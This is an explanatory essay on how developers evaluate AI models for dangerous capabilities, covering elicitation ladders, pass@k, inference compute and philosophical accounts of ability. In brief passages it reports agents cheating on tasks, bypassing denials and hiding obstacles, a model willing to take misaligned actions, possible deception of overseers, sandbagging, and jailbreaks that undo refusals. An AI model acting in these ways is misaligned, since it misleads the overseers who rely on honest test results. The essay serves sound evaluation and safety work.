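# Proximate and distant dangerous capabilities in AI model evaluations

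## What separates a proximate dangerous capability from a distant one?

Developers of large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or advising on the design of a biological weapon. The result depends on both the model and how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task when a tester first asks for it, then succeed once the tester rewords the request, lets the model run programs, or trains it on similar tasks. Distance is a matter of degree, but a dangerous capability is *proximate* if the model shows it reliably under ordinary use, with little or no further work, and *distant* if the model shows it only after more work.

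"Proximate" and "distant" are not settled terms. Researchers more often write about latent capabilities (already encoded in the model but not shown under ordinary prompting), elicited ones (drawn out by a tester), accessible ones (within reach of a person with a given kind of access) and taught ones (added by later training). These labels overlap, and writers use others, such as "rare or suppressed" capabilities in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). To agree on the labels, researchers would need to agree on what a capability is, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of a rigorous conception of capabilities among the field's open problems. An older philosophical question about what "can" means underlies that problem.

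### Models, prompts and evaluations

A trained language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well, and they then stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. An ordinary user supplies only a prompt, the text the model responds to. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model, usually with far less data than the original training. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is conventional software around the model that passes the model's output to tools, stores notes and feeds the results back, so the model can work through many steps. Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model's best performance on a task, using any of these methods.

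Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, calls all such improvements "post-training enhancements". It divides them into methods that modify the weights, such as fine-tuning, and methods that change how people use the model, such as scaffolding, tools and prompt engineering. Anyone with a paid account can rewrite a prompt or build scaffolding, but to change the weights, a person needs either the weights themselves or a fine-tuning service that the developer offers. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and modify them.

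Anthropic, an AI developer, describes an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. For an agent, a model that acts over many steps, the evaluator also supplies tools and an environment. A dangerous-capability evaluation has a set of tasks, a score and a capability threshold, the level at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Developers and regulators set these thresholds in different ways. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for example, concerns models that could replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team needs to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran automated tests and tests with human participants, and concluded that the model could not replace that expertise. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment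 of the public evidence, this conclusion depends mostly on the models' failure to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Its reliability therefore depends on how well the tests elicited the models' capabilities in those areas.

A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because people already have other tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to measure "harmful capability uplift", the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model that finds fewer software flaws than a free scanning program may add little to what an attacker could already do.

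### Capability and propensity

Evaluators distinguish capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do, because a model may rarely use a skill it has, or readily attempt something it does badly. In its textbook chapter on evaluations, CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, contrasts what a model can do when directed with the behaviours it prioritises by default.

Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) uses "safety eval" only for tests of propensity, which measure how much a model tends to cause or contribute to harm rather than specific capabilities. For each input, the evaluator asks, "did the model do the right thing?" Anthropic had used the term more broadly in February, when its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document released with the model) counted dangerous-capability evaluations as safety evaluations. So a claim that a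 model did well on its safety evaluations may or may not cover what the model is able to do.

Propensity scores measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of model tests, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026, the share for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon was 8.0%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials or conceal the obstacles that kept them from finishing a task. Propensity findings also lead to different decisions than capability findings. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a developer that finds strong hacking or biology skills may make the model decline certain tasks for the general public, while one that finds that the model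 lies or takes actions it wasn't assigned may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

Proximate and distant capabilities are easiest to confuse when a model refuses a task. If a model declines to look for flaws in a program, it scores zero on that task, and the evaluator learns nothing about its skill. Evaluators therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that a model may also refuse a request at first, then supply the information after several follow-up questions. Anthropic recommends giving the model a failing grade if it responds inappropriately at any point in the simulated conversation.

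In practice, evaluations do not cleanly separate capability from propensity. *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, a forum essay, argues that most current evaluations are either capability evaluations or propensity evaluations whose results depend heavily on capability. For example, a model may do well on a test of whether it deceives its overseers because it is honest, or because it tries to deceive them but lacks the skill. In the second case, the good result may not hold for a more skilled successor. Anthropic needed to judge both propensity and capability in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and separately judged that the model was too weak at deception to invalidate the evidence. If Anthropic had judged the model capable of such deception, good behaviour in the tests would have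 been much weaker evidence.

### The ladder of interventions

Evaluators can arrange elicitation methods as a ladder, from a plain request up to heavy training on new data. The example below and its scores are invented. An evaluator has 100 programs, each with one known flaw, and counts the programs in which a model finds the flaw. Each rung includes the help from the rungs below it. The effort estimates are rough and vary a great deal with the size of the model.

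| Rung | Access needed | Rough cost | Flaws found in 100 programs (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | An ordinary account | One response per program | 2 |
| Better prompts | An ordinary account | Hours or days of a skilled person's time | 4 |
| Repeated sampling, ten attempts | An account that allows many requests | Ten times the price of one attempt, plus checking | 9 |
| Tools and scaffolding | A programming interface to the model, and a computer to run the tools | Days to months of engineering, and longer runs | 22 |
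| Light fine-tuning | The weights, or the developer's fine-tuning service | Tens to thousands of examples, and modest computing | 29 |
| Heavy training on new data | The weights, or unusually deep access to the developer's systems | A large new data set, specialist staff and substantial computing | 40 |

With a plain request, the evaluator types the task as any user might and takes the first answer. Better prompts change only the text. The evaluator may describe the task more fully, tell the model to reason in steps or put worked examples before the question. The number of examples is often small. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), a study of 24 traits in language models, used eight.

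Repeated sampling leaves both the model and the prompt as they were. A model usually generates text with some randomness, so ten attempts can give ten different answers. Evaluators report the result as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a success rate of 4% would rise to about 34% over ten attempts. The invented model reaches only 9%, because its chances are uneven. It finds the flaw in a few easy programs nearly every time, and in most of the others it would go on failing however often the evaluator tried. Someone must also recognise the right answer among the ten. For a software flaw a quick test can settle that; for advice on a laboratory experiment there may be no cheap check, and then the extra attempts are worth much less to an attacker than the formula implies.

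With tools and scaffolding, a model can run a program, read the error message and try again, instead of guessing from the text of the code. The score then measures the model and the surrounding software together, so two teams with different scaffolds may report different scores for the same weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that better scaffolding and more computation at the time of answering accounted for part of the gain in some of the record benchmark results of late 2024, and that the extra computation generally makes a model more expensive to use.

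Light fine-tuning is the first rung that changes the model's weights, and it can use very little data. In the study of 24 traits, the researchers fine-tuned models on 50 demonstrations of a trait, and they also tried prompting and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Across all methods, 216 of 240 runs shifted the intended trait by at least the minimum the researchers had set. Those traits were propensities, though, and improving a hard technical skill may well take more than 50 examples.

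Heavy training on new data might involve weeks of computing on a large collection of flawed programs with expert explanations. The weights may then hold new knowledge. The invented model now finds 40 flaws, and it is no longer obvious how many to credit to the original model and how many to the collection.

The order of the rungs is a convention. A person who already has the weights of an open model may find it easier to fine-tune on 50 examples than to spend months on scaffolding, while a customer of a closed service may be able to do only the scaffolding. A single scale of distance therefore combines at least two quantities, effort and access, and which of two capabilities is nearer can depend on which quantity is measured.

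### Stopping too low, climbing too high

Suppose the developer of the invented model has set its capability threshold at 20 flaws. An evaluator who stops at repeated sampling reports 9, and the developer releases the model without extra safeguards. A customer then builds a decent scaffold and gets 22. The elicitation gap, the difference between what the evaluation obtained and what better elicitation would obtain, is 13 flaws. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues more generally that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but cannot establish an upper bound with current methods. *The Singapore Consensus* likewise holds that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

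That limitation matters more because developers rely on tests that their models fail. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how companies justified releases by what their models could not do. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation organisation METR said that they relied implicitly on low benchmark scores. Buck Shlegeris, another evaluations researcher, predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. His prediction was premature, at least for the most advanced chemical and biological weapons, because the verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 still rests largely on what the models failed to do.

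A short ladder is sometimes reasonable. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for developers, accepts easy tests and weak elicitation if the developer will be doing the full evaluation properly by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. If the invented model scored 0 on every low-effort rung, and models of its size had never gained more than a few points from tools, the developer would learn little from an extensive search. Nearer the threshold, the developer needs a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold to allow for later improvement and anything the evaluators missed.

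The opposite error is to keep adding effort and credit the model with every gain. With enough data and computing, a determined team could train most large networks to do many things, including dangerous ones. If an evaluator counted all of that, nearly every large model would cross nearly every threshold, and the test would no longer help anyone decide which models need safeguards. Developers would restrict models that pose little risk, and security staff who look for flaws to repair would lose a useful tool. Anwar and colleagues list obstacles on both sides, noting that neglected scaffolding can make a model look weaker than it is and that targeted training confounds evaluation.

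An attacker with an open-weight model could also do the heavy training, so an assessment of such a model should include its results after that training. The evaluator should then compare them with the results of an older, freely available model given the same data and computing. If the new model finds 40 flaws and the older one finds 38, the new model has contributed only 2, and the danger lies mostly in the data and the expertise. If the older model finds only 10, the new model matters a great deal. This comparison applies the idea of uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues propose to training as well as to ordinary use.

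How far evaluators should go in eliciting a capability depends on who will have the model and what they could plausibly do with it. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading AI evaluations like laboratory experiments, by working out what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. A score of 9 from ten attempts without tools supports a claim about users who have no tools, but not about a customer with a good scaffold, let alone someone who has downloaded the weights.

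## What does it mean to say a model can do what it does not do?

In an invented case, an evaluator asks a model to find the flaw in each of 100 programs, and it finds 2. She then fine-tunes a copy of the model on 100 worked examples from other programs and repeats the test. The copy finds 70. Could the original model find flaws in software?

At least three histories could explain the scores. In the refusal history, the original model already had the skill but had been trained to decline such requests, and the examples undid that training. In the misreading history, the request did not make clear what kind of flaw the evaluator meant, so the model commented on programming style until the examples clarified the request. In the learning history, the model had no useful method until it acquired one from the examples.

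In *De Anima* (II.5), Aristotle distinguishes two senses in which a person can be a potential knower of grammar. Someone who has never studied grammar is a potential knower because human beings can learn it. Someone who has studied it but is busy with something else is a potential knower because she can use her knowledge whenever she wishes, if nothing external prevents her. Teaching has to change the first person before she has the knowledge, whereas the second already has it and needs only an occasion to use it. The model's capability is distant in all three histories. In the refusal and misreading histories, the original model resembles the second person, and its capability was latent. In the learning history, it resembles the first.

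We can easily tell the pupil from the grammarian if we know who went to lessons. Nobody has a comparable record of the skills a model picked up in its original training, so the 100 examples might have taught the model the skill or only prompted it to use one it already had.

Some researchers avoid the problem by counting only what a model does. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, defines a capability by the probability that a model solves a given task. Below a threshold ε, very close to zero, success is effectively impossible with the current weights. Above a higher threshold δ, the model solves the task reliably, and between the two it succeeds only sometimes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. On this view,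 a single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, since it may come from ambiguous wording or from grading software that misread the answer.

The original model lacks the capability on both definitions, and the copy has it if 70% counts as reliable. The definitions are easy to apply, but they don't distinguish between the three histories. A model that refuses every time fails as consistently as one that knows nothing about software flaws. This is a serious problem for an evaluator worried about misuse, because an attacker may find it much easier to get past a refusal than to teach the model a skill.

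### Success if the model tried

Most philosophical theories of ability concern what a person would do if she wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states the simplest version, the conditional analysis, as follows:

S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

Hume described liberty in much this way, as a power of acting or not acting according to the will. The analysis gives sensible answers in ordinary cases. Someone sitting in a chair can walk because she would walk if she tried, but she cannot fly because she would fail if she tried. The analysis could also distinguish a model that refuses to look for flaws from one that looks and fails, but it is hard to say what it would mean for a set of weights to try.

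The Conditional Analysis of Model Abilities (CAMA), a proposal from the philosophy of machine learning, does not require a model to have a will. It counts a model as trying to do a task if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at that task. One test is whether the output changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when she changes something that does not. For example, a model that is looking for flaws should point to the new line if she moves the flaw, and should still point to the same flaw if she only renames the variables. An output can pass this test and still be wrong, so a model can try to do a task and fail.

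A model has a capability if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. These include the prompt, the sampling method and the other software around the weights. In practice, the evaluator runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks how often the rest succeed.

The definition requires the model to be trying because reliable success under some conditions can be a coincidence. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model has not added anything, and it would still output 57 if the question were 24 plus 34. A model that has memorised the answers to a test raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it succeeds reliably on those questions but not on new ones.

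CAMA handles much of the invented case well. In the refusal and misreading histories, most of the 98 failures were not attempts to find flaws, so the evaluator discards them. In the learning history, the original model may have pointed to lines that looked suspicious and been wrong about nearly all of them, and the evaluator counts those failures. However, if only two outputs remain, two successes are weak evidence of a reliable skill. CAMA may also overrate a model that understands software poorly. Such a model may give different answers when the variable names change, and the evaluator would then discard its worst failures as non-attempts.

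CAMA identifies a model by its weights and architecture, so the fine-tuned copy is a new model and the score of 70 belongs to the copy. If the fine-tuning took very little computing compared with the original training, the result is indirect evidence that the original already had the capability. If the evaluator had instead put the same 100 examples into the prompt and obtained the same score, the success would count directly as the original model's, because the weights would not have changed and a prompt is only a background condition. CAMA treats the boundary of a model as largely a convention, to the point where very complex scaffolding may create a new model. This is reasonable for keeping evaluations consistent, but it is less satisfactory as an account of what was in the weights beforehand, since the same examples lead to different verdicts depending on whether they are used for fine-tuning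 or prompting.

### Masks and finks

The conditional analysis has well-known counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so the conditional is false of her on that occasion, although she surely has the ability. CAMA mostly avoids this problem because it requires reliable success over many attempts.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer describes a harder case, in which someone has a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they resemble drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he is incapable of choosing to, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one. A comparable case is a model with perfect refusal training, which no prompt could get to attempt a harmful task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed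 the capability.

Some philosophers respond by requiring that the agent have a practically available action that would lead to success if the agent tried it. For a model that produces text, we can treat an action as more available the more likely the model is to produce text that carries it out. Refusal training then makes the action less available, and perfect refusal training makes it unavailable. On this account, the boundary between refusal and incapacity is gradual, which is consistent with how real refusal training works against some prompts and fails against others.

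Philosophers found a related pair of problems with defining dispositions by what would happen in a test, such as defining a fragile glass as one that would break if struck. A glass stuffed with packaging is still fragile, though it would survive the blow. The packaging is a *mask*, which blocks the effect but leaves the disposition in place. A glass that would turn into steel just before the blow landed would also survive, though it is fragile now. Whatever produces that change is a *fink*, because the test conditions alter the property being tested.

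Refusal training seems to hide a model's capabilities without removing them. It changes the weights only slightly compared with earlier training, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) can defeat it, and later fine-tuning can easily undo it. Content filters, which are separate programs that block harmful outputs, even more clearly leave capabilities intact. If a filter caught every report of a software flaw, the combined system could not deliver one, but the model would be as skilled at finding flaws as before.

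Fine-tuning is more like a fink, although it usually works in the opposite direction from the glass. A dead wire might have a device that makes it live whenever anyone touches it. Someone who touches the wire gets a shock and wrongly concludes that it was live all along. The evaluator makes the same mistake in the learning history if she credits the original model with 70 flaws. In the refusal history, her fine-tuning is like taking the packaging out of a glass that was already fragile.

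The encyclopedia also covers a group of philosophers who define an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, which lets them say that a masked ability is still there. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this approach inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Randolph Clarke objects that a person is unable, in an ordinary sense, if something would prevent her from succeeding and it is not up to her whether it does. This objection has some force for AI, because whether a mask matters depends on who can remove it. A customer behind a perfect filter cannot obtain the flaws, whatever skill the weights contain, but the developer can switch the filter off. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any filter.

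Philosophers often deal with such cases by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when she is on court with a racquet and ball. The refusing model has a general ability to find flaws, but lacks the specific ability under an ordinary prompt. A model that recites memorised answers lacks the general ability, but has a specific ability wherever users ask only the memorised questions. A person who has never played tennis lacks even the general ability to serve, and the distinction does not settle whether 100 examples let a model use an ability it already has, as a racquet does, or teach it a new one, as lessons do.

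### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists face a similar problem with infants and animals, and they distinguish competence from performance. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. For example, an English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows how to conjugate the verb. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urges researchers who test machines to use the same distinction.

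Infants drop their toys without apparent concern for gravity, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that unsupported objects fall. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones. Other researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among humans and taught him American Sign Language, to test whether chimpanzees fail to speak only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to English. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, so Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

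The puppet show taught the infants nothing about gravity and changed only how the psychologists measured their knowledge, whereas the work with Nim consisted largely of instruction. If he had mastered the syntax, he would have shown that a chimpanzee, like Aristotle's pupil, can learn a language, but not that he already knew one. A clearer prompt is closer to the puppet show, because it may remove incidental demands of the task without teaching the skill. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a finding by Hu and Frank that such demands can hide what a model is capable of. Fine-tuning on 100 worked solutions is closer to Nim's lessons. Failure after good training would be evidence that the model had neither a hidden skill nor the ability to learn it quickly, but success would not show which of them it had.

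Ideally, an evaluator would look for the competence directly. Anwar and colleagues describe one approach in which a model has a capability for addition if some circuit, a working part of the network, can perform addition, whether or not that circuit is active. The evaluator could then search the original weights for such a circuit before any fine-tuning. This would answer the question about the 70 flaws, but they note technical problems that limit the approach in practice, and finding software flaws is a much less well-defined skill than addition.

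### A number for a deployment

An evaluator deciding whether to release a model may not need to know what was in its weights. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses a practical definition of capability, partly because its author has no precise way to separate skills from propensities. It defines a capability as a number, produced by an evaluation, that sets an upper bound on how high particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer first chooses the measure, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month. She then builds a similar or easier task, elicits the best performance she can on it, and uses the result to estimate a bound for the original measure.

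Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates how far a person could push the model towards dangerous performance, for instance by fine-tuning it or building scaffolding. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates how far inputs in deployment might unlock dangerous behaviour, and must account for sandbagging.

Suppose we measure risk in the invented case by the number of flaws found in 100 programs. If the developer sells access with no fine-tuning, she needs an upper bound on the number customers could find using prompts and scaffolding. That number could be far below 70, or close to it if customers can get the same effect by pasting the examples into a prompt. If the developer also offers fine-tuning, the bound must be at least 70. She doesn't need to know in either case whether the model already had the skill or learned it from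 the examples.

This is a considerable advantage, but it gives "capability" an unusual meaning. The number rises when the developer opens a fine-tuning service, even though the original model's weights have not changed. It describes a model in a particular setting, so anyone interested in the same weights in another setting has to repeat the evaluation.

The definition is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's argument that evaluations establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because the two bounds concern different things. The 70 is a lower bound on what anyone could ever get from the model. It becomes an upper bound for a deployment only if the developer can argue that her testers elicited at least as much as the users will. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team, a group of testers who play the attackers, with 100 full-time contractors. Such a team probably has more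 people and more skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, but no developer could plausibly assemble a team to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The developer can repeat the tests as methods improve, and if the model runs only on her own servers, she can respond to what she finds. She can no longer withdraw the model once people have downloaded the weights.

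### When almost any network can do almost anything

The number of training examples has so far stayed at 100. Without a limit, even an untrained network, whose weights are random, could become any trained model of the same design. "The model can do this after fine-tuning" would then be true of almost any large network and almost any task.

Training a skilled model from random numbers differs from fine-tuning only in degree, and there is no clear point at which the evaluator stops testing the old model and starts building a new one. Redwood Research makes a similar observation about GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. GPT-2 could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt, if someone trained it directly on that task. But if the training succeeded, we would learn little about GPT-2 as it was before.

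Unlimited sampling makes the idea of capability trivial in the same way. A program that ignores its prompt and picks every token (a word or fragment of a word) at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a 1 in 10^94 chance of producing any given 20-token answer. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually produce every correct answer of that length, but it would be absurd to say that it can therefore find flaws in software.

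A claim that a model can do something it does not do should specify the actor, the data and the budget. Let S(b) be the highest score that a particular actor, with a particular source of data, can obtain from a model for a budget b. Since the actor need not spend the whole budget, S(b) never falls as b rises. With an unlimited budget and unrestricted data, S(b) is close to the maximum for almost every large network, so comparing two networks is uninformative. At a modest budget, S(b) may be 70 for one model and 5 for another. If the actor, data and budget are the same for both, the difference must come from the models. S(b) therefore describes the model under stated conditions, much as solubility describes a salt in a given liquid at a given temperature.

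According to the modal analysis of ability in philosophy, a person can do something if she does it in some possible situation that meets a condition C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is only a template for an analysis until someone specifies C. "The model can do it after fine-tuning" is also a template, with three blanks that an evaluator has to fill in.

Saying that a model can learn a task with a hundred examples and an afternoon of computing is a very different claim from saying that it can do so with 100,000 examples and a month. The source of the examples also matters, though it is easier to overlook than the budget. Someone has to write the worked solutions, and a person who could not find a security flaw on her own would struggle to write them. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) found that a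 few high-quality demonstrations often recover a skill that researchers have hidden, but warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable where no such demonstrations exist. It also matters who does the training, because a security firm may already employ people who can write the solutions, while a lone customer may not know what a good one looks like.

Filling in the blanks makes the claim meaningful, but it does not show where the skill came from. Anwar and colleagues argue that when a few well-chosen examples change a model's behaviour, it is unclear whether the elicitation protocol revealed an existing capability or induced a new one. The same can happen with a prompt. A model that can add can also multiply if the prompt explains in full detail how to do so by repeated addition. An evaluator who credits the model with multiplication overestimates it, because her instructions supplied part of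 the method.

They also suggest that ideas from game theory, such as the Shapley value, might help divide the credit between a language model and the other parts of a system. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. The 100 examples can be treated as a part. The original model scores 2 without them, the examples score 0 without a model, and together they score 70. The model contributes 2 if it is added first and 70 if it is added second, for an average of 36. The examples contribute 0 or 68, for an average of 34. This is a fair way to split the total, but the split is the same in the refusal, misreading and learning histories.

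To find out whether the examples taught the model the skill or brought out one it already had, the evaluator has to vary what the examples contain. If the skill was already in the weights, quite different examples, or perhaps a better prompt, might bring it out just as well. If the examples taught the skill, the gain should shrink when she removes the parts that explain how to find a flaw.

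## How much can prompts, repeated attempts and tools add without retraining?

If a model succeeds after an evaluator changes only the prompt, the number of attempts or the software around it, it can't have learned the skill from additional training examples. Ordinary customers can make the same changes, so a developer has to assume that some will. How much these changes help depends on what limited the model in its first attempt.

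### Prompt wording and worked examples

A better prompt helps most when the model has misunderstood the task. Worked examples matter especially for a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a list of questions with more questions.

Examples do not always make up for that missing training. METR gave the base version of GPT-4 a short demonstration of how an agent should behave, but it completed only 5% of a set of fairly easy tasks. The researchers had spent a day or two on the prompt and thought that more work would probably have raised the score.

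METR concluded that slightly different prompting or scaffolding can also easily reduce performance by accident. It ran two open-source agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model as its own very simple agent, and both did noticeably worse. A low score from one untested setup is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and trying several prompts takes little effort.

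Prompting stops helping when the model interprets the task correctly but still cannot do it. If an evaluator keeps adding instructions after that point, she is supplying part of the method herself.

### Longer reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. An agent can also work for longer, which gives it time to test ideas, find mistakes and start again. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a model uses while working on a task. Researchers usually measure it in tokens.

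In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger compute budgets than evaluators normally allow. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When a run grew too long for a model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary, a method called compaction. The models could also submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain from increasing budgets beyond those typically used in published evaluations.

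| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical budget, in tokens | Extended budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
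| HealthBench | Responses to medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The typical budgets on the two software benchmarks were already large, so the small gains there do not mean that long runs are useless. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's July 2026 summary of this work, reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget grows from 1 million tokens to 10 million.

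HealthBench is an exception. A budget more than 600 times the usual one barely raised scores, and all six models levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks this is because extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit (a way of taking advantage of a software flaw), and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. If so, long runs should improve a model's ability to attack software more than its advice on laboratory experiments, which it can't quickly test. HealthBench is only indirect evidence for this, since it covers clinical conversations and not laboratory work.

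### Many attempts at the same task

An evaluator can make many separate attempts instead of one long run. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. This chance can be high even when p is very small. For a model with p = 0.5%, it reaches one half at 139 attempts and about 92% at 500, and reaching 99% takes another 419. An evaluator who made only five attempts, the number that McFadyen and colleagues made at each task in each condition, would see no success about 97.5% of the time.

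This capability is distant by the definition used here, despite the 92%. Someone who asks once will almost certainly get nothing useful, while someone who makes 500 attempts will probably succeed at least once. A score therefore means little without the number of attempts. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's figure of 99.2% "within four attempts" for GPT-6 Astra on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its compiled form. The success rate on a single attempt would be about 70% if every task in the test were equally hard, but 99.2% if the model solved the same tasks every time.

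This uncertainty is much greater when the success rate is low. Suppose a model's success rate averages 0.5% over 200 programs. The formula predicts that 500 attempts would raise its score to 92%, but this assumes that the model has the same 0.5% chance of finding the flaw in every program. If it always finds the flaw in one program and never finds any of the others, its score would stay at 0.5%. If it has a 5% chance on 20 programs and no chance on the other 180, its score would rise to about 10%.

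Repeated attempts on the same program are correlated, so a model that fails once is more likely to fail again. The attempts all come from the same weights and may all repeat the same misconception. An attacker who cares about one particular target does not know whether the model has a small chance of success or none, and each failure makes it more likely that the model has none.

Failed attempts on a benchmark also cost only money, while a failed attack on a real network may alert its defenders. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out. The attacker has at most a 20% chance of succeeding before being shut out, however many attempts she makes. A failed laboratory procedure may also use up scarce materials or injure someone. In such cases, the success rate on the first attempt matters far more than pass@500.

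### Choosing the right answer

Pass@k counts a correct answer even if nobody could have identified it among the wrong ones. At a success rate of 0.5%, 500 attempts produce an average of 2.5 correct answers and 497.5 wrong ones. If a checking program, or verifier, accepted every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, it would pass about five wrong answers, and only about a third of the accepted answers would be right.

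McFadyen and colleagues measured how much more models gain from repeated submissions when they receive feedback on whether each answer is correct, rather than only confirmation that it was saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7. Success did not differ significantly between the two conditions on the other three benchmarks. The number of submissions models needed to make 90% of their total gain also varied, from three or fewer on FrontierMath and HealthBench to 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

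Even the results without feedback are somewhat generous, because the researchers credited each run with its best submission. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so an imperfect verifier can still be useful.

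An attacker with a private copy of a program can test thousands of exploits on it without alerting anyone. For this kind of work, pass@k may be a fair estimate of what she could achieve. It is a poor estimate for tasks where the only way to check an answer is to act on it.

### METR's 2024 study

In March 2024, METR tried to measure how much a team could gain from prompts, tools and selection together, to learn how large a safety margin developers should leave for improvements made after a test. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, including building a simple web service, repairing a faulty server, a few beginner hacking challenges and many questions that required research or estimation. METR expected the tasks to be moderately easy for agents of the time. The tasks did not test dangerous capabilities, but METR hoped that gains on them would give some idea of the gains to expect on tests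 that did.

METR first tested the base version of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that let it run commands and Python programs. This agent completed 5% of the tasks. Replacing the base model with the version OpenAI released in June 2023, in the same scaffold, raised the success rate to 30%. METR then kept the released version and improved the scaffold by adopting OpenAI's message format and adding tools for browsing, editing files, handling images and structured reasoning. Finally, METR had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model, a second model trained to score actions, to choose among them. With all of these additions, the agent completed 38% of the tasks.

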